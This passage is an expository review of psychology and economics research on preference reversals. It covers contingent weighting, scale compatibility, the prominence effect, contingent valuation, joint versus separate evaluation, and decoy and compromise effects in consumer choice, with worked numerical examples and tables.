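If most reversals come from overpriced $-bets, an explanation has to say why people overprice them. Tversky and his co-authors used a *contingent weighting* model, in which the importance of each attribute depends on the task. The model comes from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988). For a gamble that pays a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing, people who are choosing rank gambles by

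log p + a log x

and people who are pricing rank them by

log p + b log x.

The numbers a and b measure how much the prize counts relative to the probability, a when a person chooses and b when she sets a price. If a and b are equal, she will never reverse her preference. If b is larger than a, the prize matters more when she sets a price than when she chooses.

For example, the P-bet might offer a 94 per cent chance of $3 and the $-bet a 50 per cent chance of $6.50. The P-bet's advantage in probability is log(0.94/0.50), or 0.63 in natural logarithms. The $-bet's advantage in prize is log(6.50/3), or 0.77, which the model multiplies by the exponent. The two advantages are equal when the exponent is 0.63/0.77, or about 0.82. The P-bet ranks higher if the exponent is below 0.82, and the $-bet ranks higher if it is above. A person with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9 will therefore choose the P-bet but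 put a higher price on the $-bet.

The model also gives the sure sum that is as good as each gamble. Because a sure sum has a probability of 1, this sum is x × p^(1/a) in choice and x × p^(1/b) in pricing.

| Equivalent sure sum | 94% chance of $3 | 50% chance of $6.50 |
|---|---|---|
| In choice (a = 0.7) | $2.75 | $2.41 |
| In pricing (b = 0.9) | $2.80 | $3.01 |

Moving from choice to pricing adds 5 cents to the value of the P-bet and 59 cents to the value of the $-bet. If an experimenter offered this person $2.90, she would take it over either gamble, although she priced the $-bet at $3.01. Such overpricing of the $-bet is the most common pattern in the diagnostic table. The effect extends to other bets, because the logarithm of the ratio between a bet's values in pricing and in choice is proportional to log p, where p is the chance of winning. That logarithm is about 20 times as large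 for a 10 per cent chance of winning as for a 90 per cent chance, and it is zero when winning is certain.

*Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, by Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, describes how the researchers fitted the model. Each of the 18 pairs in the diagnostic experiment has its own tipping point, like the 0.82 above. According to the model, participants who choose the P-bet have an exponent below that point, and those who choose the $-bet have one above it. The researchers found the exponent, a, that best fitted each participant's choices and the exponent, b, that best fitted the order of their prices. For 87 per cent of the 179 participants, b was larger than a.

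That figure adds little to the evidence from the reversals, since any model of this form can produce them only with a larger b. The model's fit to the prices is more informative. When the researchers predicted the logarithm of each person's prices from log p and log x, the median multiple correlation was .95. People consistently gave the prize more weight when pricing bets than their own choices implied it should have.

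### Why would a price give the prize more weight?

*Scale compatibility* is the hypothesis that an attribute weighs more when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky give two reasons to expect it. Turning a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which makes errors more likely and may reduce the probability's influence. A question about dollars may also direct attention to the dollar amounts in the gamble. They compare this to a stove, which is easier to use when its knobs are arranged like its burners.

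If the effect depends on prices and prizes sharing a scale, prizes that are not money should produce fewer reversals. The three researchers tested this with 248 students and six pairs of gambles. Three pairs offered money, including the pair in the worked example. In that pair, 57 per cent of students chose the 94 per cent chance of $3, but only 26 per cent gave it the higher price. The other three pairs offered prizes such as a 92 per cent chance of a weekend at an Oregon coastal resort or an 8 per cent chance of a week in Hawaii. Students chose the P-bet about equally often with both kinds of prize (63 per cent for money and 66 per cent for the rest), but they gave it the higher price 33 per cent of the time when the prizes were money and 54 per cent when they were not. Predicted reversals made up 41 per cent of answers for money prizes and 24 per cent for the others.

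The change came almost entirely from the prices, as scale compatibility predicts. Reversals still occurred, perhaps because people can estimate what a trip to Hawaii costs and then treat it as a sum of money. Other differences may also have contributed to the change, since the researchers did not match the two sets of gambles in value or odds, and a dinner for two differs from cash in more than its units.

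A prediction task avoids that problem, because everyone can see the same information. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky told 77 students the 1986 market value of twelve companies, in billions of dollars, and each company's rank by 1987 profits. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by that value. Chevron had the higher 1986 value ($18.0 billion to Dow Chemical's $15.5 billion), but Dow had the better profit rank (16th to Chevron's 26th). On average, students who predicted dollars put Chevron ahead, while those who predicted ranks put Dow ahead. Across all pairs in which one company had the higher past value and the other the better profit rank, students predicting dollars favoured the company with the higher past value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for students predicting ranks. The students had no reason to bargain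 and no gambles to value, and they could win $75 for the most accurate predictions.

### Starting from the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic originally explained high prices for $-bets by *anchoring and adjustment*. A person who prices a gamble starts with the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the chance of not winning, but she doesn't lower it enough. This hardly affects the price of a P-bet, which needs little adjustment, but a $-bet such as a 31 per cent chance of $16 needs a lot, so its price stays too high.

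Scale compatibility and anchoring can work together, since a person asked for a sum of money will probably start from a sum of money. David Schkade and Eric Johnson found evidence for this when they had people price gambles and rate them from 0 to 100 by moving a pointer. According to Slovic and colleagues, people's first settings were already higher for the $-bet in pricing and higher for the P-bet in rating, and their final settings kept the same order. Ratings from 0 to 100 resemble percentages, so a probability is a natural starting point. When Schkade and Johnson manipulated the starting points in a further experiment, reversals between prices and ratings became less common, so the starting point affects the final answer.

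But anchoring cannot be the whole mechanism, because compatibility effects also occur when nobody has to produce a number. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky described imaginary students by a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another. People who predicted a grade in a third course favoured the student with the better grade 58 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people who predicted a rank. The researchers then asked 78 other people only which of two students would do better, with half predicting who would get the higher grade and half who would get the higher rank. The gap shrank to 56 against 49 per cent but remained statistically significant. The participants came from different universities, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that producing a number adds substantially to the effect.

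### Where people look

If a question about money draws attention to prizes, people should spend more time looking at them. Schkade and Johnson showed people gambles on a computer that displayed one feature at a time and recorded how long each stayed open. People spent 56 per cent of the time on prizes when pricing and 51 per cent when choosing. The difference was larger when their preferences reversed, and it disappeared when their answers were consistent.

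In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) tracked eye movements instead. Their 24 participants made 100 choices and set 100 prices, with real money at stake. When choosing, participants looked at a gamble's probability an average of 4.3 times and its prize 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and the prize 6.7 times. The researchers also estimated exponents like those in the contingent weighting model, which averaged 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices, so the weights moved in the same direction as attention. People who looked more at prizes did not reliably reverse more often, but that comparison included only 22 people, too few to rule out a link.

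Choosing and pricing differ in more than the use of money. People compare two gambles when they choose but usually see one at a time when they price. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, therefore compared pricing with ranking. Thirty people priced 120 gambles one by one, and 29 ranked the same gambles in groups of six. Everyone then chose between them in pairs. Those who priced the gambles looked at prizes 1.42 times as often as at probabilities, while those who ranked them looked at prizes only 0.73 times as often. Ranking six gambles on one screen requires more looking back and forth, but the result was the same when the researchers counted only eye movements within a single prize or probability.

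The reversals changed direction too:

| Way of evaluating | P-bet choices followed by a higher evaluation of the $-bet | $-bet choices followed by a higher evaluation of the P-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 47% | 5% |
| Ranking | 9% | 46% |

Scale compatibility explains why the usual reversal becomes rare when people answer without using money, but not why the opposite reversal becomes common, since neither choosing nor ranking uses a money scale.

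Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors also measured how much attention contributed to overpricing. They estimated each person's attitude to risk from 32 separate choices and used it to calculate what every gamble should have been worth to that person. On average, people priced $-bets €4.41 above that amount and P-bets €1.18 above it. Each additional look at the prize of a $-bet went with a price about 3.4 cents higher. People looked at these prizes about nine times, so looking accounts for roughly 30 cents of the €4.41. Counting looks is a crude measure of attention, but such a small share makes it hard to argue that looking at the prize itself inflates the price. The eye movements may instead be a sign that people are giving the prize more weight. Controlling where participants looked would test this directly, but none of these experiments did so.

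### The company a gamble keeps

Bordalo and colleagues attribute the reversals to what people compare a gamble with, not to whether they answer with a choice or a price. Their *salience theory* holds that people give too much weight to the outcomes in which the options contrast most. When a person chooses between the 97 per cent chance of $4 (the P-bet) and the 31 per cent chance of $16 (the $-bet), the sharpest contrast is between winning $16 and winning nothing, but this happens less than 1 per cent of the time because the P-bet rarely loses. The next sharpest is between nothing from the $-bet and $4 from the P-bet, which happens 67 per cent of the time and favours the P-bet. When she prices the $-bet alone, she compares it with having no gamble, and the $16 stands out. In this theory, choosing and pricing are the same mental operation, so she should stop reversing if she priced each gamble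 with the other in mind.

One test of this prediction used the same pair of gambles. Among people who chose the P-bet, the average prices in isolation were $4.60 for the P-bet and $5.20 for the $-bet. When people priced the gambles in the context of the choice, the averages were $4.30 and $4.10, so the P-bet had the higher price. The evidence is fragile, because each person priced each gamble only once and the comparison is between group averages. The average price of the P-bet was also higher than the $4 it could pay, so some participants must have named prices that made no sense.

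Two larger experiments failed to find the effect. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 256 people online and another 64 with eye-tracking. Some participants priced each gamble alone, and others priced it with a second gamble on the screen. The second gamble did not reduce prices or reversals, even for the pair that Bordalo and colleagues had used. As predicted, the more people in the eye-tracking experiment looked at the second gamble, the less they asked for a $-bet. But they did not look at it often, and each look lowered the price only slightly. Context may therefore influence prices a little, but it does not explain most reversals.

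### What compatibility leaves unexplained

When b is larger than a, the contingent weighting model implies that people overprice both gambles, the P-bet only slightly. But in about a quarter of the cases in the diagnostic experiment, people underpriced the P-bet, with or without also overpricing the $-bet. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky accept that these cases and the occasional circular choices need further explanation. Random error is an obvious candidate.

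A second difficulty came from an experiment that varied the form of the answer more finely. Two hundred students chose between gambles, priced them, and did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make two gambles equally good. Some supplied a probability, for example the chance of winning $125 that would be as attractive as a 33 in 36 chance of winning $50. Others supplied a prize. The researchers inferred each student's preference by comparing her number with the one in the original gamble. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the P-bet.

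| Task | Small prizes ($2 to $40) | Prizes about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 71% | 80% |
| Filling in a probability | 72% | 74% |
| Filling in a prize | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing | 29% | 56% |

The gap between the two matching tasks strongly supports scale compatibility. Both tasks required a number and involved the same two gambles, yet students favoured the P-bet much more often when the number was a probability. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* reports the same kind of bias under tighter controls, with an attribute carrying more weight when people express a trade-off in units of that attribute.

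Choosing uses neither dollars nor probabilities as its scale, so if compatibility were the only influence, the results of choosing would fall between those of the two matching tasks, but they do not. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky concluded that people also rely more on the most important attribute when they choose, which is called the prominence effect, and that for most people this attribute is the probability of winning. If so, choices are distorted as well as prices.

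The prominence effect does not explain another result in the table. When both prizes were multiplied by 25, the share of choices favouring the P-bet rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of prices favouring it rose by 27. If the model's exponents are fixed, the larger prizes should have changed nothing, because the tipping point depends only on the probabilities and the ratio of the prizes, which stayed the same. People may become more cautious when the sums are large, but then the weights depend on the stakes as well as the task.

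There is also no independent way to measure how compatible an attribute is with an answer, as Slovic, Griffin and Tversky acknowledge. A price in dollars clearly matches a payoff in dollars, but it is less obvious that a rating from 0 to 100 matches a probability. If researchers judge compatibility after seeing the results, they can use it to explain almost any result.

Other psychologists have placed the change at a different stage of the decision. In William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn's *expression theory* (1987), people evaluate a gamble the same way in every task and differ only in how they translate that value into a price or a rating. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) found that their data fitted neither expression theory nor contingent weighting, and proposed that people combine probabilities and prizes by different rules in different tasks. Under certain conditions, people seemed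 to add the two when rating how attractive a gamble was and to multiply them when setting a price. A higher probability then raises a gamble's rating by the same amount whether the prize is large or small, but raises its price more when the prize is large. In this account, people value money and chance the same way in every task, and the question changes only how they combine the two.

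## Does the form of the answer change preferences outside gambling?

Few people have to set a price on a gamble, so preference reversals would matter less if they happened only with gambles. The 1988 paper that introduced contingent weighting also includes a road safety problem, in which two ways of asking the question produced a larger disagreement than any of the gambles did.

### Lives against money

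Tversky and colleagues told respondents that about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents in Israel and that the transport ministry was considering two programmes:

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When respondents chose between the programmes, 67 per cent took X. Other groups did a matching task, filling in one missing number to make the two programmes equally good.

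A researcher can work out from a match which programme the respondent should choose. Suppose the cost of X is missing and a woman writes $40 million. She is then willing to spend $28 million a year more than Y costs to save 70 more lives. X actually costs $43 million more than Y, so she should choose Y. Only 4 per cent of the matches implied a choice of X.

The extra lives saved by X cost about $614,000 each. Two-thirds of the people who chose were willing to pay that, but almost none of the people who matched were. Different people did the two tasks, so the result does not show that anyone contradicted herself. An experiment Slovic had published in 1975 comes closer to showing that. His participants first matched pairs of options, such as baseball players described by batting average and home runs, or typists described by speed and accuracy. In a later session, they chose between the options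 they had made equal. If they had been indifferent, they should have chosen each option about equally often. Instead, they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute.

This is the prominence effect again, in which the most important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. Slovic reports that it appeared in all the varied problems in the 1988 paper. A person making a choice only has to decide which option is better, so she can pick X because it saves more lives and think no further. That is easy, and it gives her a reason she can defend to other people. She can't fill in a missing cost this way, because she has to decide how much money a life is worth.

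Scale compatibility, the tendency of an attribute to weigh more when the answer is in the same units, does not explain the result on its own. It would favour Y when the missing number was a cost, but X when it was a number of deaths. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared more kinds of answer. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or named an equivalent sum of money. Ratings fell in between. Judging the strength of a preference calls for a graded answer but gives results similar to choosing, so the important difference seems to be whether people have to work out a trade-off.

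It isn't obvious which answer the ministry should follow. Someone who chooses X may have ignored the cost, while someone who fills in a cost may have started from the $12 million in the next row and adjusted it too little.

### Money now or later

Naming a price is a kind of matching, since the price is supposed to be as good as the thing priced. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used pricing in this way in their 1990 study of the causes of reversals, which included certain but delayed payments. Participants chose between options such as $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years. They also stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept for each.

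Participants chose the smaller, earlier payment 74 per cent of the time but put the higher price on it only 25 per cent of the time. More than half of the answers were reversals. As with the gambles, the main cause was overpricing, here of the larger, later payment. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the pattern, because neither payment was risky.

The two answers imply different degrees of patience. For someone who discounts future money at a constant yearly rate r, the earlier payment is worth more today if

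1,600/(1 + r)^1.5 > 2,500/(1 + r)^5,

which is true when r is above 13.6 per cent. An economist who inferred r from this person's choice would put it above that figure, and one who inferred it from her prices would put it below.

People priced the payments one at a time, which might have caused the reversals, so the researchers also collected ratings of how attractive each payment was. Like a price, a rating is given to one payment at a time, but it is not a sum of money. The ratings agreed with the choices, so considering the payments separately was not enough to make people favour the larger one, as they did when they had to answer in dollars.

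### Cleaner air or a better computer

Economists cannot look up the price of a wetland or clean air, so many of them use *contingent valuation*, a survey method in which people imagine a market for an environmental improvement and say what they would pay for it. Gregory and colleagues recount that in 1989 a United States appeals court gave such surveys equal standing with evidence from people's behaviour when officials assess what polluters owe.

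Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, tested whether these surveys would produce reversals. Participants compared an improvement in air quality with an improvement in a consumer product, such as a better computer, and also stated how much they would pay for each. The researchers expected participants to favour cleaner air when comparing, because people then look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air seem nobler. They expected pricing to favour the computer, because everyone has some idea what a computer costs. Both predictions were correct, and 41 per cent of respondents said the air was more valuable but put a higher price on the computer.

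A person who cares more about the air may still offer less for it, without being inconsistent, because she thinks somebody else should pay. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1993), in *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments*, describe respondents who say that air pollution harms them but that industry is responsible for cleaning it up. In an earlier survey by Irwin, 35 per cent of respondents refused to name a price or offered nothing for cleaner air, although their other answers showed that they valued it highly. Irwin's later experiments partly answer this objection, because one version of the comparison was "For which of the two improvements would you pay more?" People who object to paying for clean air should have picked the computer there too.

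Gregory and colleagues think the trouble is that people can value something strongly without valuing it in dollars. They cite a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a loss to society a death from various causes was, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's answers should have been 100 times as large. For a death from alcohol, the average answer was 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages correlated at .94.

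People agreed closely about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of 100. They may have ignored the standard, but even then a researcher could learn nothing from the dollar values. Similarly, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in a small area of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes.

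Some prices may be less arbitrary than others. Schulze and colleagues borrow the idea of a *crystallized* value from survey research. Someone who has often thought about what a thing is worth to her, or has bought it many times, has a settled answer that the wording of a question is unlikely to change. They describe an experiment in which students said what they would pay to avoid tasting an unfamiliar bitter liquid. The average was $2.60, with a variance of 15.80, when students had only read about the liquid, and $2.27, with a variance of 5.06, after they had tasted it. An auction lowered the average further, to $1.95, but left the variance about the same. Tasting the liquid seems to have reduced the spread of answers more than practice in a market did. The experiment did not vary the question, however, so the smaller spread does not prove that the students would have given the same answers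 to a different one.

Some evidence supports surveys of this kind, as their results often come within about 50 per cent of estimates from house prices or the cost of travelling to a site. But most of those comparisons involve goods that people have already paid for indirectly, for example by buying a house in an area with cleaner air. Gregory and colleagues propose that surveys of less familiar goods should first find out which aspects of an environment matter to people, then have them weigh each aspect separately, and then combine the weights into a value. Other people can check this calculation, but the researchers say there is no earlier dollar value for the result to match.

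### Seeing one option or two

Willingness to pay can also reverse when the form of the answer stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said what they would pay for each (*joint evaluation*), while the rest saw only one (*separate evaluation*). On average, students who saw both would pay $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller, while those who saw only one would pay $20 for the larger or $24 for the smaller.

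The difference between $20 and $24 could easily be due to chance (p = .1), so students may not have preferred the smaller dictionary when they saw only one. There is much stronger evidence for the change between joint and separate evaluation (p < .001).

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who see only one dictionary have to rely on the cover, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

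Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested the idea with a single attribute in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew only that higher scores were better, so they understood the number but had no way to tell how good it was. They gave an average rating of 5.13 to a score of 1,100 and 5.84 to a score of 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.04 and 8.30.

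If this causes the reversals, a little background information should remove them. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One had less distortion, and so better sound, but held only 5 discs, while the other held 20. Hsee told half the participants that distortion in most players ranged from .002 to .012 per cent. The table gives average willingness to pay and the results of another experiment, in which students set salaries for programmers who would use an unfamiliar computer language.

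| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player: .003% distortion, 5 discs (range not given) | $228 | $212 |
| CD player: .01% distortion, 20 discs (range not given) | $204 | $256 |
| CD player: .003% distortion, 5 discs (range given) | $222 | $222 |
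| CD player: .01% distortion, 20 discs (range given) | $186 | $177 |

Once people knew the range, they would pay more for the player with better sound whether they saw one player or two.

The CD player results support Hsee's explanation, but they also make these reversals weaker evidence that people construct their preferences. A student who sees both dictionaries learns that a second-hand music dictionary can have 20,000 entries, and can then reasonably offer less for one with 10,000. Standard choice theory allows people to change their valuations when they get new information. The participants who evaluated CD players may have wanted good sound all along without knowing which numbers indicated it.

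Missing information is a less convincing explanation in two other cases. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Anyone could throw away the broken pieces and still have the better set, and people who saw the sets side by side preferred the larger one. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked participants about settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave $600 to the participant and $800 to the neighbour, and another gave $500 to each. When participants compared the two, 75 per cent found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the second higher. People who gave separate ratings still saw both settlements, but they answered on a scale instead of choosing, which could account for some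 of the difference.

Comparing options helps people judge the dinnerware, but it can mislead them in other choices. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare several options when they choose and then experience only the one they chose. A shopper may pay extra for a television whose picture looks slightly better than the one beside it in the shop, then never notice the difference at home. Evaluating the televisions separately would have been a better guide to how much she would enjoy the one she bought.

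### Choosing and rejecting

Eldar Shafir avoided the problem of unequal information by showing everyone both options and changing only the question. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), he asked some participants which of two divorced parents should be awarded sole custody of a child, and others which should be denied it. Parent A was average in most respects. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems.

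When custody must go to one of two parents, awarding it to one means denying it to the other. The share of people who award custody to parent B and the share who deny it to B should therefore add up to about 100 per cent. Shafir found that 64 per cent awarded custody to B and 55 per cent denied it, a total of 119 per cent. He argued that people look for reasons in favour of an option when asked to choose, and for reasons against it when asked to reject. Parent B had striking strengths and weaknesses, and so gave people more reasons of both kinds.

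This finding has not held up well. *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project by Klein and colleagues (2018), gave the custody problem to about 7,900 people. About 46 per cent awarded custody to B and 48 per cent denied it. The total was below 100, which is a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave results like his, two gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect. The average effect was almost exactly zero.

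The form of the question might still make some difference. Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997 that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. An option with many strong good and bad features would then be preferred more often under choosing than under rejecting if it was the better one overall, and less often if it was the worse one. Chandrashekar and colleagues found some support for this idea. Even if Wedell is right, a researcher would have to know which option people liked better before predicting how the question would affect them. The replications did not support Shafir's simpler rule that options with more good and bad features attract both more choices and more rejections.

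### Changing strategy with the task

People may use different methods to reach a decision even when the question stays the same. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people know several decision strategies and pick one based on how much effort it takes and how good a decision it is likely to produce. A careful strategy is to score each option on every attribute, multiply each score by the attribute's importance, and add up the results. A quicker one is to compare the options on only the most important attribute.

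These strategies can disagree even when a person's values stay the same. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and gives her commute a weight of 3, and light and size a weight of 2 each. She scores two flats from 0 to 10:

| Flat | Commute (weight 3) | Light (weight 2) | Size (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6 | 42 |

She takes the second flat if she adds everything up, but the first if she is in a hurry and looks only at the commute, even though what she wants from a flat hasn't changed.

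In an experiment published in 1976, Payne had found that people switched strategies when they had more options. Participants chose an apartment from a set of 2, 6 or 12, turning over cards to learn about features such as rent and noise. Payne recorded which cards they turned over and had them think aloud. With two apartments, participants looked at much the same information about both and weighed advantages against disadvantages. With six or twelve, they tried to eliminate some apartments quickly based on a few features, then examined the rest more carefully. A high-rent apartment with many attractions could therefore be a serious candidate in a pair but be eliminated from a larger set before the participant learned about its attractions.

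Time limits have a similar effect. When Payne, Bettman and Johnson gave people 25 seconds to choose among several gambles, the participants worked faster and became somewhat more selective about what they looked at. With a 15-second limit, they also shifted towards comparing the gambles on one feature at a time. The researchers' computer simulations suggested that this was sensible, because under severe time pressure some quick strategies led to better choices than a careful one that was cut short.

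These experiments provide evidence mostly about how people search for information. They do not show how often a change of strategy reverses someone's preference between two particular options, which depends on how the options compare on the attributes the person skips. They do suggest how people could have stable views about rent, noise or commuting and still have no fixed ranking of apartments until they settle on a method for combining those views.

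## Can an option nobody wants change which of the others people prefer?

Payne's participants had up to twelve apartments to consider, so they understandably skipped some of the information. But option-set effects also occur when people choose among three products and have only two facts about each to compare.

Suppose a shop sells two beers, and half the customers buy each one. A six-pack of the cheap beer costs $1.80 and scored 50 out of 100 in a blind tasting. A six-pack of the good beer costs $2.60 and scored 70. The shop then adds a third beer, which costs $2.20 and scored 40. Nobody has a reason to buy it, because the cheap beer costs less and tastes better, but adding it can increase sales of the cheap beer.

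### Two conditions on adding an option

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the condition that adding or removing other options leaves the relative odds of choosing x over y unchanged. If P(x|S) is the share of people who choose x from a set S, and T is a larger set that contains S, then

P(x|S) / P(y|S) = P(x|T) / P(y|T).

If the third beer takes 20 per cent of sales, it must take 10 points from each of the others, leaving them with 40 per cent each.

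*Regularity* is a weaker condition, that adding an option cannot raise the share of one that was already there:

P(x|T) ≤ P(x|S).

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that every violation of regularity also violates independence, but independence can fail while regularity holds. If adding an option increases x's share of choices, the other original options must together lose share, so the odds of choosing x over at least one of them must change.

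Stable preferences guarantee regularity as long as people learn nothing about the old options from the new one. When a new beer is added, a customer with a fixed ranking of beers either switches to it or buys the same one as before. She never switches from one old beer to another, so the addition cannot make her more likely to choose any of the old ones. This remains true if her ranking varies randomly from day to day, provided the variation does not depend on which beers are on the shelf.

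The table uses invented sales figures to show how three different additions could affect the two original beers.

| Third beer | Effect | Share of cheap / good / third beer | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 / 50 | |
| $2.65, score 71 | Similarity | 48 / 27 / 25 | Independence |
| $3.40, score 90 | Compromise | 35 / 45 / 20 | Independence |
| $2.20, score 40 | Attraction | 58 / 40 / 2 | Independence and regularity |

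In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Amos Tversky explained this in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature that matters to her, rules out the options that lack it, and repeats this until one is left. If a shop adds a second good beer nearly identical to the first, customers who start with quality split between the two, while those who start with price still buy the cheap one. The effect is poor evidence that people construct their preferences, because it can occur when every customer's priorities stay the same.

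The *compromise effect* works in the other direction. The $3.40 beer is closer to the good beer than to the cheap one, so it should take more buyers from the good beer. Instead the good beer, now the middle option, loses fewer buyers than the cheap one. In the table its share still falls, from 50 to 45 per cent, so regularity holds. A stronger compromise effect could push its share above 50 per cent and violate regularity too.

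In the *attraction effect*, the new option is a decoy that one of the original options dominates, meaning the original is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The dominating option is called the target, and its rival is called the competitor. Here the cheap beer is the target, and its share rises from 50 to 58 per cent.

### The original experiments

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. The beers described above come from this study. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, and by an average of 9.2 percentage points overall. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent.

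Most of those comparisons were between groups. To see whether individuals switched, the researchers had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. In 69 of about 550 choices, a student picked the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent. Students made the opposite switch 40 times. The decoys therefore accounted for a net change in about one choice in twenty, and many of the other switches were probably noise. Some students may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

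Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger attraction effects among 372 students:

| Option | No decoy | Decoy for this option | Decoy for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: $1.90, quality 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer: $2.80, quality 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
| Car: 24 miles per gallon, ride quality 83 | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car: 33 miles per gallon, ride quality 73 | 61% | 76% | 33% |

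Castillo points out that researchers use "the attraction effect" for two findings, only one of which violates regularity. To test regularity, a researcher has to compare an option's share with a decoy to its share without one. The $1.90 beer's share rises by 12 points, from 31 to 43 per cent, which is half the difference between the last two columns.

Simonson predicted and tested the compromise effect in the same study. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. For example, 48 per cent of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair when it was the middle option, compared with 26 per cent when it was at one end. This is hard to explain if students traded functions against repairs at a fixed rate. Each step up the range added eight functions and two percentage points of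 risk, so students should have chosen the top option if they thought one step was worthwhile and the bottom option if they did not.

A student who gets less out of each extra function could sensibly prefer the middle calculator, but that does not explain how students chose apartments. In one group, half the students chose an apartment 6 miles away with a condition score of 75 over one 11 miles away with a score of 90. Simonson told another group about a third apartment, 1 mile away with a score of 60, but said it was unavailable. In that group, 66 per cent chose the 6-mile apartment, although both groups could rent the same two apartments.

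### A reason to choose

Simonson's explanation was that people who are unsure what they prefer look for the option with the best reasons behind it. A person may not know how much quality is worth to her, but she can be certain that the cheap beer is better than the decoy. In *Reason-based choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky extended this idea to decisions more generally. They proposed that people often construct reasons to resolve a conflict and to justify their choice to themselves and others.

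If people choose the target because it is easy to defend, they should choose it more often when they expect to defend their choice. Simonson told some students that their choices would stay confidential and others that the class would evaluate them by name. In the confidential group, an option's share was on average about 24 points higher when it was the target than when its rival was. Among students who expected an evaluation, the difference was about 41 points. The compromise effect was hardly any larger in that group than in the confidential one. A separate group of 100 students thought that choosing a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, and some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy".

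Simonson also had students think aloud. One had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket as 10 out of 10 and variety as 4. Supermarket A was the closest but had the least variety. Supermarket C had the most variety and was closer than supermarket B. The student first picked A because distance was so important, then noticed that C was better than B on both counts and said, "so I will change my decision and choose C." Comparing C with B gave the student no information about whether C was worth a longer trip than A.

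This student was not unusual. Simonson found that when students began by saying that one attribute was more important, 82 per cent of their target choices agreed with the importance ratings they had given beforehand. The figure was only 39 per cent when they did not begin this way. The evidence comes from 21 students, but it shows people departing from priorities they had stated a few minutes earlier.

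### Changing weights and counting wins

A decoy could also change how much each attribute matters. The quality scores of the original two beers span a range of 20 points. Adding a beer that scores 40 widens the range to 30, which may make the same 20-point gap seem less important. That would help the cheap beer, whose weakness is quality. Huber and colleagues tested this idea by comparing decoys that widened the range more with decoys that widened it less. Both kinds raised the target's share by about 13 points, so range alone cannot explain the effect.

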